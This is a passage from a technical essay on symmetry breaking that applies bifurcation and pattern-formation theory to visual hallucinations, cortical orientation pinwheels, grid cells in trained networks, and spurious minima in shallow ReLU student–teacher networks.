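When λ decreases, the saddles converge on an unstable symmetric point, after which a minimum remains. Arjevani and Field use this to explain how spurious minima arise in a family of small networks.

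### Branches that the lemma does not find

An isotropy subgroup with a one-dimensional fixed-point subspace is always maximal, meaning that no larger isotropy subgroup except Γ itself contains it. Generic branches, however, do not always have maximal isotropy. According to *Little groups of irreps of O(3), SO(3), and the infinite axial subgroups*, the conjecture that they do, so that a system loses no more symmetry than it must, was part of the folklore of phase transitions and gauge theory for twenty years, until Jarić showed in 1983 that it does not hold in general. Field and Richardson found whole classes of groups for which it fails, in *Symmetry breaking in equivariant bifurcation problems* (1990) and related papers.

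A small example shows what goes wrong. Take three variables whose signs can change independently and which can be shifted cyclically, but not exchanged in pairs. This group has 24 elements. Up to fourth order, the most general reduced loss is

−(λ/2)(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + (A/4)(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴) + (B/2)(x₁²x₂² + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₁²).

Let A and B be positive and different. For λ > 0 there are 26 nonzero critical points. Six have one nonzero variable, eight have three of equal size, and twelve have two of equal size and one zero. The branching lemma gives the six and the eight. Any of the twelve with x₃ = 0 is fixed only by the identity and the sign change of x₃. The points (±√(λ/A), 0, 0) are also fixed by the sign change of x₂, so the isotropy of the twelve is not maximal. Sixth-order terms can make x₁ and x₂ slightly unequal in size, but they cannot remove the branch. All twelve are saddles here,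 but non-axial branches can be stable in other systems, and Arjevani and Field stress that generic branches in gradient systems are typically not axial.

For some groups, the lemma does not establish any branches. *Equivariant bifurcations in 4-dimensional fixed point spaces* (2015) describes three infinite families of finite groups, discovered by Lauterbach and Matthews, that act on four-dimensional space. Every non-trivial isotropy subgroup in these families has a two-dimensional fixed-point subspace, and the lemma extends to fixed-point subspaces of any odd dimension but generally not to even ones. Matthews combines earlier theorems to show that a gradient system, such as one defined by a loss, always has a non-trivial branch in a two-dimensional fixed-point subspace with quadratic terms.

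A system can also have structure that its symmetry group does not capture. In the model of Franci and colleagues, the value that an agent gives an option depends on the other values through three kinds of connection. This restricts the model more than Sₘ × Sₙ symmetry alone does, and with at least four agents and four options it often produces branches beyond those given by the equivariant branching lemma. A neural network's loss also has additional structure, because it applies an error measure to a sum of identical units. One has to work out for each architecture whether this structure creates extra branches or makes a generically nonzero coefficient vanish.

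### Coefficients, distant minima and copies

The outcome of a bifurcation can depend on the coefficients as well as on symmetry. Matthews treats a problem in which a spherical state loses stability in 25 directions at once. In the plane of states with the symmetry of a cube, symmetry and the gradient property still allow three different arrangements of equilibria. The numerical values of the quadratic coefficients are needed to determine that there are three branches, all of them saddles. The same difficulty arises for neural networks, where the coefficients also depend on the training data.

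The procedure also needs a symmetric state that loses stability. In the network from the last section that multiplies its input by three weights in a row, the origin never loses stability under weight decay, and analyzing the network near the origin does not reveal the nonzero minima.

Symmetry does not determine which stable configuration a network reaches, or which copy of that configuration. The copy depends on the starting weights and the noise in training, and it hardly matters for predicting configurations, but the choice between different configurations does. In the model of four units with the added cubic term, the state with one unit above three others is stable from λ = −1/7 to λ = 5, while the even split becomes stable at λ = 1 and remains so as λ increases. Both are stable between 1 and 5, so two networks with the same loss and the same symmetry can reach different splits from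 different starting weights.

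## Where has pattern-formation theory already predicted neural representations?

Pattern-formation theory extends the last section's reasoning from a handful of interchangeable units to quantities spread over a plane, such as the temperature in a fluid layer or the activity in a sheet of brain tissue. Neuroscientists have used it to explain the geometric shapes that people see under certain drugs, the layout of preferred orientations in the visual cortex, and the hexagonal activity of some units in networks trained to keep track of position. Only the last case concerns artificial networks, and it is the most disputed.

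### One unstable wavelength, a few patterns

Let u(x) be the deviation of some quantity from its uniform value at point x in a plane. Suppose the governing equations are the same at every point and in every direction. Their symmetry group is then the Euclidean group, which consists of all combinations of translations, rotations and reflections of the plane.

Any small deviation is a sum of plane waves e^(ik·x). The wave vector k is perpendicular to the wave's crests, and its length |k| is 2π divided by the wavelength. A translation multiplies each wave by a phase factor that depends on k, so linearised equations with translation symmetry cannot mix waves with different k. Rotational symmetry then makes the growth rate depend only on |k|.

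In many systems, each point excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. Very short waves average out over the excited neighbourhood, and inhibition suppresses very long ones, so the growth rate is highest at some intermediate wavenumber k*. When the growth rate at k* rises above zero, all waves with |k| = k* become unstable at once. This is called a Turing instability, after Alan Turing, who described it for chemical reactions in 1952.

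The equivariant branching lemma does not apply directly because the Euclidean group is not compact and there are infinitely many unstable wave vectors, which form a ring. The usual remedy is to consider only patterns that repeat on a chosen lattice. This leaves two pairs of opposite wave vectors on a square lattice and three pairs on a hexagonal one. The lemma then gives stripes and squares on the square lattice, and stripes and hexagons on the hexagonal lattice. The restriction to a lattice excludes patterns that never repeat, although the symmetry does not rule them out.

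On the hexagonal lattice, choose three wave vectors with k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0, which puts them at 120 degrees to one another. Let the complex numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃ describe the heights and positions of the three waves. Up to third order, the reduced equation for the first is

dz₁/dt = λz₁ + a z̄₂z̄₃ − b|z₁|²z₁ − c(|z₂|² + |z₃|²)z₁,

and the other two follow by permuting the indices. Translations explain the quadratic term. Every term in the equation for z₁ must pick up the same phase factor as z₁ when the pattern moves, and z̄₂z̄₃ does so because −(k₂ + k₃) = k₁. On the square lattice no product of two amplitudes has the right factor. Two waves on the ring can thus drive a third wave on the ring only if they are 120 degrees apart.

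The quadratic term comes from a cubic term in the reduced loss that is proportional to the average of u³ over the plane. If a is positive, patterns with a large average u³ have lower loss. The table compares the three patterns, each scaled so that the average of u² is 1.

| Pattern | Waves | Highest value | Lowest value | Average of u³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | one | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Squares | two, at 90 degrees | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
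| Hexagons | three, at 120 degrees | 2.45 | −1.22 | 0.82 |

Reversing the sign of a stripe or square pattern only shifts it, so the pattern's average cube is zero. Hexagons have tall, isolated peaks and shallow troughs. If a is negative, inverted hexagons, which have deep holes, have the advantage instead.

With a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 2, stable hexagons appear at λ = −0.0005, slightly before the uniform state loses stability. Stripes exist as soon as λ is positive, but they are unstable until λ = 0.01. Both patterns are stable between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.04, and only stripes are stable above that. In a system that stays the same when u changes sign, a must be zero, and with the same b and c, stripes are stable as soon as they appear.

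### Geometric hallucinations

In the 1920s the psychologist Heinrich Klüver began to catalogue the shapes that people report seeing after taking mescaline. He sorted them into four groups, which he called form constants: tunnels and funnels, spirals, lattices such as honeycombs, and cobwebs. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* 

 describes the same recurring shapes in people exposed to flickering light or magnetic fields, and in people with migraine or epilepsy. The shapes usually appear in both eyes and move with them. Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *What Geometric Visual Hallucinations Tell Us About the Visual Cortex*, conclude that they arise in the brain and not in the eye.

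In 1979, Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan proposed an explanation for the geometric hallucinations that some drugs cause. They treated the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, as a plane with Euclidean symmetry. In their model, a drug makes the neurons more excitable until their uniform resting activity becomes unstable, and stripes, squares or hexagons of activity appear on the cortex. The person sees this pattern translated back into the visual field.

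Stripes on the cortex appear in the visual field as tunnels, funnels or spirals, depending on their orientation. Away from the centre of gaze, a point at distance r and angle θ in the visual field activates cortex near the position (ln r, θ). A cortical stripe is a line along which p ln r + qθ is constant, for some numbers p and q. If q = 0, r is constant and the stripes appear as concentric circles, like a tunnel. If p = 0, θ is constant and they appear as rays, like a funnel. All other stripes appear as spirals. Squares or hexagons on the cortex appear as lattices whose cells grow towards the edge of vision.

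This model describes patches of light and dark, but cobwebs and many lattices consist of thin lines. V1 neurons respond to the orientation of edges, so Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2001), in *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex*, let the activity depend on preferred orientation φ as well as on position. Long connections in V1 tend to link neurons with similar preferred orientations, and they run along the direction of that orientation. Rotating only the positions would destroy this alignment, so a rotation must also add the same angle to every φ. Bressloff and colleagues call this combined operation a shift-twist.

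Under this action, each unstable wave can depend on orientation in two ways. Reflecting it across its own wave vector either leaves it unchanged (an even wave) or reverses its sign (an odd wave). For odd waves, the reflection that exchanges k₂ and k₃ reverses the sign of z₁ but not of the product z̄₂z̄₃, so the quadratic term must vanish and three-wave coupling gives odd hexagonal patterns no advantage. The same Euclidean group therefore leads to two different lists of patterns, depending on how it acts on the unstable waves.

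Bressloff and colleagues drew the predicted patterns, mapped them into the visual field and found counterparts for all four of Klüver's groups. This agreement supports the theory, but fairly weakly, because they compared the shapes by eye with images that psychologists had described decades earlier. The results also depend on the details of the lateral connections, so the theory allows several patterns and does not determine which one a given drug should produce.

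*Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population* restricted flicker-induced hallucinations to grey blobs moving around a ring, and its measurements suggest that these arise where the theory places them, in visual cortex that preserves the layout of the visual field. The theory covers only geometric hallucinations, though, and people report other kinds too. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* analysed written reports from visitors to a stroboscopic light installation, who described scenes with a story as well as geometric forms and kaleidoscopic patterns.

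The theory's symmetry assumption is also questionable. Preferred orientations vary across V1 in a pattern with roughly the same spacing as the predicted activity. Veltz, Chossat and Faugeras (2015), in *On the Effects on Cortical Spontaneous Activity of the Symmetries*, argue that this pattern cannot be ignored. They replace the full Euclidean group with the symmetries of a periodic network, which amounts to forced symmetry breaking because the cortex is not the same at every point.

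### Pinwheels in the visual cortex

The map of preferred orientations in V1 is itself a test case for pattern-formation theory. In primates and carnivores, preferred orientation changes smoothly along the surface of V1, except at isolated points called pinwheels, around which every orientation occurs. *Monochromaticity of Orientation Maps in V1 Implies Minimum Variance for Hypercolumn Size* notes that the maps of distantly related species differ mainly in scale, and that rodents have no such maps.

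Theorists describe an orientation map by a complex number z(x) at each point x of the cortex. Its magnitude measures how selective the neurons there are, and its phase is twice their preferred angle, because an edge turned by 180 degrees is the same edge. Pinwheels are the points where z = 0. In 1998 the physicists Fred Wolf and Theo Geisel assumed that the map grows out of an unselective state, with z = 0 everywhere, under equations with Euclidean symmetry. They also assumed that changing all preferred orientations by the same angle leaves the equations unchanged, which is a further symmetry.

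This second symmetry multiplies z by a phase factor e^(iα). No quadratic term in z and z̄ is multiplied by the same factor, so the equations contain no quadratic terms. Without them, hexagons are no longer favored, and which pattern forms depends on the cubic terms.

The density of pinwheels can be calculated by counting the zeros in a sum of many independent waves with random phases. The average number of zeros per unit area is the average of |k|² divided by 4π. If all waves have the same wavelength Λ, then |k| = 2π/Λ and the density is π/Λ², so a square of side Λ, called a hypercolumn, contains on average π pinwheels. A spread of wavelengths raises this number by 1 percent if the standard deviation of |k| is 10 percent of its mean, and by 9 percent if it is 30 percent. Wolf and Geisel concluded that a map with a much lower density must have lost pinwheels after it formed, as pairs of them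 met and cancelled.

Such losses are common in models. In some, pinwheels annihilate until mostly stripes remain, and in others they settle into a regular crystal. By contrast, *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* describes real maps as irregular arrays that never repeat exactly. In 2005, Wolf found a way to stabilise irregular maps. If neurons interact over distances longer than Λ, a stable map can contain many waves of equal height with evenly spaced directions, but only one wave from each opposite pair k and −k. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose from n pairs, so the theory predicts a large family of maps. Their layouts differ, but when n is large their pinwheel densities are all close to π.

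Matthias Kaschube, Wolf and colleagues tested this in 2010 with maps from ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, which are small African primates. According to *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis*, the average pinwheel density was within 2 percent of π, and the three species also agreed in the distances between neighbouring pinwheels and in how much the density varied between patches of 1 to 30 hypercolumns. The ancestors of these animals separated early in the evolution of placental mammals.

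Later measurements of pinwheel density mostly agree with the predicted value of π. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* gives 3.09 for cats and lists mouse lemurs among the species that fit. The tammar wallaby, the marsupial in the title, fits less well. Six animals had a mean density of 2.62 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the standard error is about 0.16 and π is more than three standard errors above the mean. The sample is small, but the wallaby is also the most distantly related species in the comparison, so it may be a real exception to the common design.

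A density of π alone is weak evidence for the theory of long-range interactions, since random waves of a single wavelength have the same density. The other statistics are stronger evidence because they differ from those of random maps. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* examined a rival explanation, in which orientation maps arise from random connections between the cortex and the nearly regular grid of output cells in the retina. The maps this model produces deviate from the measured layouts.

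Another explanation is based on wiring length. Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, find about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel across species and trace the constant density to a fixed number of neurons per hypercolumn. Interactions between the orientation map and other maps in the same tissue could also matter. Symmetry is therefore a good explanation of the pinwheel statistics, but not the only one. Unlike the lists in the previous section, the prediction concerns an average over a large family of configurations, and the theory does not single out any of them.

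### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They are active whenever an animal stands at any corner of an imaginary hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means that the animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Place cells, in the hippocampus itself, are typically active in one or a few spots.

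Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, trained artificial networks on this task, using a simulated animal that wandered through a square box 2.2 metres wide. Recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in at the next time step, received the animal's velocity and had to output the activity of simulated place cells. A simpler one-layer network received the place-cell activity directly. The hidden units' preferred positions depended on the targets in the same way in every architecture. Broad, bell-shaped place fields led to square grids. Fields with an inhibitory surround led to irregular, blotchy patterns, which became hexagonal if the hidden activations also could not be negative.

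The derivation concentrates on the last step of the network, in which hidden activations G produce place-cell activity P through weights W. For a single hidden unit, let g be the list of its activations at all positions, scaled to length 1. With the best output weights, the squared error is

‖P‖² − gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ.

Each entry of Σ measures how similar the place-cell activity is at two positions. Minimising the error means maximising gᵀΣg, so g should be an eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue.

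The symmetry here comes from the room. If the place cells cover it evenly, Σ depends only on the distance between two positions, and away from the walls its eigenvectors are plane waves. The eigenvalue of each wave is its squared amplitude in a single place field. A bell-shaped field contains mostly long waves. In a square room the longest ones run along the walls, and adding two perpendicular ones gives a square grid. A field with a suitable surround has its largest eigenvalues at wavevectors on a ring |k| = k*. All waves on the ring then have the same eigenvalue, as does every mixture of them, which explains the irregular patterns.

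The ban on negative activations breaks the tie in favor of hexagons. Sorscher and colleagues replaced the ban with a smooth penalty on negative values and expanded the penalty in powers of g. Its cubic term couples triples of waves whose wave vectors add up to zero, and on a single ring these can only form an equilateral triangle, which produces a hexagonal pattern. More directly, the earlier table shows that among patterns of equal average square, hexagons have a minimum of only −1.22, compared with −1.41 for stripes and −2 for squares, so they need the least correction to become non-negative. Any activation function that treats positive and negative values differently can also favor hexagons, because it removes the symmetry g → −g that would rule out a cubic term.

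This is not strictly a bifurcation, because no control parameter crosses a threshold and the objective selects among equally optimal patterns. But symmetry still makes waves of equal length equivalent and determines which terms can distinguish between their combinations.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that replacing tanh with ReLU raised the units' average hexagonal score at every strength of weight decay they tried. Many irregular units remained alongside the hexagonal ones, as in the brain.

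### How much of the grid was in the target?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, objected that path integration contributes little to these grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser and form of the target. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like a grid, even though a network needed only one unit above the threshold to be counted as having grids. Neither networks trained to output coordinates nor those with bell-shaped place fields developed grids.

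Grids appeared with one particular target, a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales a set of numbers to be positive and add up to 1. The published descriptions specified a narrow bell curve minus a wider one of the same height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found the softmax version in the code. Networks trained on the published target produced no grids.

A calculation shows why this detail matters. Suppose the surround is twice as wide as the centre, whose width is σ. If both curves have the same height, the surround has four times the volume. In suitable units, the eigenvalue is then 9 for the uniform wave, k = 0, and only 0.09 for the ring. With softmaxes, the two curves have equal volume and cancel at k = 0, so the eigenvalue there is 0. The largest eigenvalue, about 0.22, then lies on a ring with a wavelength of about 6.5σ. The target therefore determines whether the largest eigenvalue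 lies on a ring and how large that ring is. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing of the grids followed the width of the chosen place fields.

They also varied the heights of the two bell curves. As expected, no grids appeared outside the range in which theory predicts a large enough ring, but most networks inside that range did not develop grids either. In a dense search around the most favourable heights, one run out of 1,086 did at least as well as the softmax target, and two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly. When the researchers gave the place fields varied sizes and several centres each, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked position but no longer developed grids.

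Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already covered these results, since it predicts grids only for certain targets, and that the softmax target works robustly across place-field widths. They also released code in which bell-shaped targets produce grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They noted that the robustness test covered widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas grids were highly sensitive to width between 8 and 20. The new code used a different architecture and produced square lattices, which disappeared when they reduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. They also found that changing tanh to ReLU raised scores for square patterns even more than scores for hexagonal ones, which the theory does not predict.

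Both sides accept that the spectrum of the target largely determines whether grids can form. The same targets also produce grids in networks that receive no velocity input. The dispute is mainly about what the grids explain. The original experiments are weak evidence that path integration leads to grid cells. They work better as a test of pattern-formation theory, although the theory has a serious gap. A ring in the spectrum appears to be necessary for these grids but is not sufficient, and the theory does not predict which networks with such a ring will develop a grid.

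The theory applies to the brain only if place cells cover space evenly as a population and each cell has an inhibitory surround. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) checked both assumptions against recordings of place cells and found that neither is likely to hold.

Recent work links path integration to the shared orientation of grid cells. In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out that models based only on encoding position produce hexagonal grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart. The square room helps to explain this. A quarter turn maps the room onto itself, and turning a hexagonal lattice by 90 degrees has the same effect as turning it by 30, so both orientations fit the room equally well. In the brain, however, neighbouring grid cells with the same spacing have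 nearly the same orientation. Networks reproduce this alignment when they must also integrate movement. When the grids are aligned, a movement shifts all the cells' patterns together, and one rule can update them wherever the animal is.

Yet in standard recurrent networks, the grid units do not seem to perform path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which units with striped patterns track position along separate directions, and the network can integrate without its grid units. The encoding objective then combines the stripes into a grid. Real grid cells also come in several groups with different spacings. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which such groups emerge as the best solution, and both use an objective that stops rewarding the separation of two positions once they are far enough apart. A linear objective keeps rewarding it and produces a single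 spacing.

In their response to reviewers, Dorrell and Whittington add that a narrow range of working parameters limits where a theory applies but does not refute it. That seems right for a theory of a particular brain circuit, which may well have the required parameters. The argument is less reassuring for anyone who wants to predict what a newly trained network will do.

Two other models relax the assumption of a fixed place-cell target. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports hexagonal activity in a recurrent network trained to predict its future sensory state. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) finds that connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells is not enough to produce both. The model it proposes does produce both, and place cells appear first, as they do in young animals. If grids still form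 when the place cells are learned, the dominant wavelength need not come from a target that the researcher designed.

### A known symmetry and a dominant wavelength

In all three cases, the relevant group consists of movements of a surface, either the cortex or the floor of a room, and the theorist knows it before looking at any data. The units of an ordinary hidden layer have no positions, so there is no equivalent of moving a pattern across them, and their permutation symmetry does little to predict which inputs they will encode. The symmetry in the grid-cell theory comes from the room, so it is a data symmetry as defined in the first section. Images have a similar symmetry because an object can appear almost anywhere in the frame, but the vocabulary of a language has no obvious counterpart. Some arithmetic tasks have an exact symmetry because adding a constant shifts every number around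 a cycle, and waves also appear in networks trained on those tasks.

The prediction of hexagons also depends on there being a single wavelength. When the wave vectors lie on a thin ring, three of them can add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle, so the cubic term favours hexagons. Sorscher and colleagues found that when a network has to learn many patterns at once, the useful waves fill a thick band, where triangles of many shapes add up to zero. Hexagons remained common in their simulations, but the argument no longer predicts them over other patterns. In a network trained on natural data, many features of different strengths compete, and the ones learned first need not be related by a symmetry.

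## Do trained shallow networks keep part of their task's symmetry?

The symmetries of an ordinary hidden layer include every relabelling of its units, and some tasks add a second symmetry that relabels the inputs. Since 2019, Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field have analysed a small network that has both. Its loss has an explicit formula, its symmetry group is finite, and training it often ends in a suboptimal minimum. Researchers can therefore compare the weights suggested by symmetry with those that training produces.

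### A student that copies a teacher

In a student–teacher problem, a fixed network (the teacher) produces the correct outputs, and a second network (the student) learns to reproduce them. Here both networks have k inputs and k ReLU units. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. All outgoing weights equal 1, so training changes only the student's k×k matrix W, whose row i contains the incoming weights of unit i. The teacher's matrix is the identity, so the target is

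ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(xₖ).

The loss is half the average squared difference between the two outputs. It depends on W only through lengths and angles, because for any two weight vectors w and v at an angle θ, the average of ReLU(w·x)ReLU(v·x) is

‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π).

*Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (Arjevani and Field, 2020) proves that the loss is zero only when W is a permutation matrix. Each unit then takes exactly one input, with weight 1, and no two units take the same input.

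The loss doesn't change when two rows of W are swapped, which relabels hidden units, or when two columns are swapped, which relabels inputs and leaves the Gaussian distribution and the target unchanged. Its symmetry group is therefore Sₖ × Sₖ, the group from the second section. The identity matrix keeps only part of this symmetry. Swapping its first two rows changes it, but swapping its first two columns as well restores it. Its isotropy subgroup consists of the operations that apply the same permutation to rows and columns, and is a copy of Sₖ. From here on, Sₖ and its subgroups refer to permutations that act on units and inputs together.

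The loss is far from convex, so nothing obvious forces its minima to be symmetric. With k = 20, every permutation matrix has a loss of zero, but their average, whose weights all equal 1/20, has a loss of about 20.6. A strictly convex loss would have at most one minimum, and that minimum would keep the full symmetry, because otherwise averaging all its copies under the symmetry would give a point with a lower loss.

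### The pattern in the trained weights

In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed that spurious minima are common in this problem for k from 6 to 20. Arjevani and Field summarise the results as suggesting that ending in a spurious minimum becomes the normal outcome as k grows, but is less likely if the student has more units than the teacher. Safran and Shamir also proved, with computer assistance, that some of these points are local minima.

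One of their examples was a 6×6 matrix with only five different entries. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, recognised its pattern as the one that a subgroup S₅ of S₆ imposes. The corresponding patterns for five units look like this, where equal letters stand for equal weights:

```
keeps S₅         keeps S₄         keeps S₃ × S₂

a b b b b        a b b b c        a b b c c
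b a b b b        b a b b c        b a b c c
b b a b b        b b a b c        b b a c c
b b b a b        b b b a c        d d d e f
b b b b a        d d d d e        d d d f e
```

In the first matrix, all units play the same role. In the second, four units share a role and the fifth differs, and in the third, the units form groups of three and two. Arjevani and Field proposed a principle of least symmetry breaking, in which spurious minima lose as little of the teacher's symmetry as possible, meaning that their isotropy subgroups are maximal, or at least large, among the subgroups of Sₖ. The groups Sₖ₋ₚ × Sₚ are maximal whenever the two parts differ in size.

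To test the principle, Arjevani and Field trained the network with k = 20 from 100 random starts. They used Xavier initialisation, drawing every weight independently from a Gaussian with variance 1/20, and ran stochastic gradient descent with 1,000 fresh examples at each step. After rows and columns were reordered, every trained weight matrix matched the symmetry pattern of S₂₀ or of one of the groups S₂₀₋ₚ × Sₚ. There are only ten such patterns with p below 10, whereas a 20×20 matrix has 400 free entries. They did not check whether each end point was a minimum, so the result applies only to approximate critical points.

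Doubling the weights of ten of the teacher's units reduces the task's symmetry to S₁₀ × S₁₀, and the trained matrices changed to patterns that match large subgroups of this smaller group. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU or with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did not change the original patterns. They also appeared when inputs were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so they do not depend on the Gaussian's rotational symmetry.

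### From k² unknowns to five

The pattern simplifies the search for minima, which can be restricted to a fixed-point subspace. For Sₖ₋₁, this subspace has five dimensions for every k ≥ 3, corresponding to the letters a to e in the middle matrix above. The group can move any of the first k − 1 diagonal entries to any other, so these entries must be equal, and the same holds for the off-diagonal entries among the first k − 1 units. The rest of the last column, the rest of the last row and the corner entry contribute one free number each. The subspace has two dimensions for Sₖ and six for Sₖ₋ₚ × Sₚ with p ≥ 2.

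Because the number of unknowns is fixed, k appears in the equations only as a coefficient, and the equations can be solved for large k. Arjevani and Field write each unknown as a series in powers of 1/√k, substitute the series into the equations and compare terms of equal order. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that an exact solution with this series exists. Square roots of k appear because the equations involve angles. If a row has about k small weights of size 2/k, together they form a component of length about 2/√k, which tilts the row by an angle of that order.

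For the family that includes Safran and Shamir's example, the leading terms are

a = 1 + 8/(πk²), b = −4/(πk²), c = 2/k, d = 4/(πk), e = −1 + (2 + 8/π + 8/π²)/k.

As k grows, all units but the last approach the teacher's weights, while the last approaches the negative of its target. For k = 10,000, W has 100 million entries, but solving the five-variable system is enough to find e = −1 + 0.00053365. The series, with one further term, gives −1 + 0.00053400. Arjevani and Field prove that the series converge for sufficiently large k and suspect that they converge for every k ≥ 3.

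They also reach these points by using the activation function as a control parameter. Leaky ReLU functions connect ReLU to the linear function σ(z) = z. In the linear network, every W whose columns each add up to 1 is optimal, so the critical points form a large flat set. Some points in this set continue as isolated critical points when the activation becomes nonlinear, and a small system of equations identifies which ones. At k = 10,000, the starting point on the flat set has e = −1 + 0.00053370, which is closer to the ReLU solution than the value the truncated series gives.

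The reduction also works for the Hessian. At a point with symmetry Sₖ, its k² eigenvalues take at most seven different values, whatever k is. When k = 20, there are 400 eigenvalues, and two of the values occur once each, three occur 19 times each, one occurs 170 times and one occurs 171 times.

### What a reversed unit costs

A unit that points in the wrong direction should be a serious mistake, but a ReLU satisfies

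ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z.

Reversing the unit that reads x₂₀ therefore adds only the linear error −x₂₀ to the output. The other units can nearly cancel this error by each giving x₂₀ a weight of 2/k. About half of them are active at any time, so together they contribute about x₂₀. The number of active units fluctuates by about √k/2, so the correction is off by roughly x₂₀/√k. The squared error is about 1/k, and the loss is about 1/(2k). The small weights b and d reduce the loss further, to (1/2 − 2/π²)/k, or 0.297/k.

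Now suppose all units are reversed. The linear error is minus the sum of all the inputs, which has typical size √k. If every unit adds 2/k times this sum to its own input, the average error again cancels, but the fluctuation is now about (2/k)·√k·(√k/2) = 1. It does not shrink as k grows, and the loss tends to 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18.

In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2021) prove that for k ≥ 9 both kinds of minimum exist in several versions, even when training also changes the outgoing weights. The table lists these minima with their losses for k = 20, computed to order 1/k.

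| Reversed units | Symmetry kept | Loss as k grows | Loss at k = 20 | Relabelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (global minimum) | Sₖ | 0 | 0 | k! |
| one | Sₖ₋₁ | 0.297/k | 0.015 | k · k! |
| two | Sₖ₋₂ × S₂ | 0.595/k | 0.030 | k(k−1)/2 · k! |
| three | Sₖ₋₃ × S₃ | 0.892/k | 0.045 | k(k−1)(k−2)/6 · k! |
| all but two | Sₖ₋₂ × S₂ | tends to 0.18 | 0.093 | k(k−1)/2 · k! |
| all but one | Sₖ₋₁ | tends to 0.18 | 0.096 | k · k! |
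| all | Sₖ | tends to 0.18 | 0.099 | k! |

To leading order, each reversed unit in the upper rows adds the same amount to the loss. The losses are all small compared with 3.4, the loss of a network with k = 20 that always outputs the target's average. The spurious minima in this problem therefore still approximate the teacher, though imperfectly.

The table also shows that symmetry alone does not identify a configuration. A network with one reversed unit has the same isotropy subgroup and the same pattern of equal weights as a network with all but one unit reversed. They differ only in the values of the five numbers, which have to be found from the loss.

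### Minima that training never finds

The families with all or nearly all units reversed came from solving the equations. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023) reports that standard training from initialisations such as Xavier's never reaches them, although they are local minima. The paper calls them hidden minima. Training does reach the families whose loss approaches zero as width grows.

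Training finds minima with one reversed unit but not those with all but one reversed, even though both kinds have the same number of copies. The number of copies therefore cannot explain the difference, although Arjevani and Field suggest it as a possible guide to how often training reaches each kind of minimum. The loss at the start of training is at least ten times higher than the loss at either kind, so it does not rule out reaching the hidden minima.

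The Hessian's eigenvalues at the two kinds of minimum agree up to terms of order 1/√k, so an explanation of training based only on the leading values of local curvature could not distinguish them. At both kinds, about half of the eigenvalues lie near 0.09, most of the others lie near 0.41, k − 1 lie near 0.25, and the remaining k + 1 grow in proportion to k.

Arjevani therefore calculated the next terms. With k = 100, the first two terms give a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.059 when all units are reversed and 0.081 when one is. The hidden minimum is flatter in its weakest direction, so if training generally preferred flat minima, we would wrongly expect it to favor the hidden one.

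These weak directions also break more symmetry at hidden minima than at the other kind. On a small sphere around a minimum, there is a point where the loss is lowest. As the radius grows, such points trace a curve, which Arjevani calls a tangency arc, and it leaves the minimum in a direction of smallest curvature. Moving in this direction from a hidden minimum separates at least two more units from the interchangeable group, while moving in it from the global minimum or the minimum with one reversed unit can separate just one.

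This distinguishes the two kinds precisely, but it does not explain why training avoids one of them. Arjevani also followed the curves numerically until they met another critical point or branched. When k = 20 and the curves could single out up to three units, this happened at a distance of 1.01 from the minimum with all units reversed and 0.81 from the minimum with one reversed. If these distances roughly indicate how much room there is around each minimum, the hidden minimum does not have unusually little. Explaining why training avoids it probably requires following trajectories from their random starting points, rather than only describing the area around each minimum.

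Another predicted type of symmetry involves six units divided into three pairs. The corresponding maximal subgroup of S₆ permutes the pairs and swaps units within them, and matrices with this symmetry have three free entries. Arjevani and Field write in their 2019 paper that they have yet to find a critical point with exactly this symmetry. The fixed-point subspace must contain a critical point, but that point can be the identity matrix, which has more symmetry. So a maximal subgroup does not guarantee a critical point with exactly its symmetry.

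### Tensors and nearby critical points

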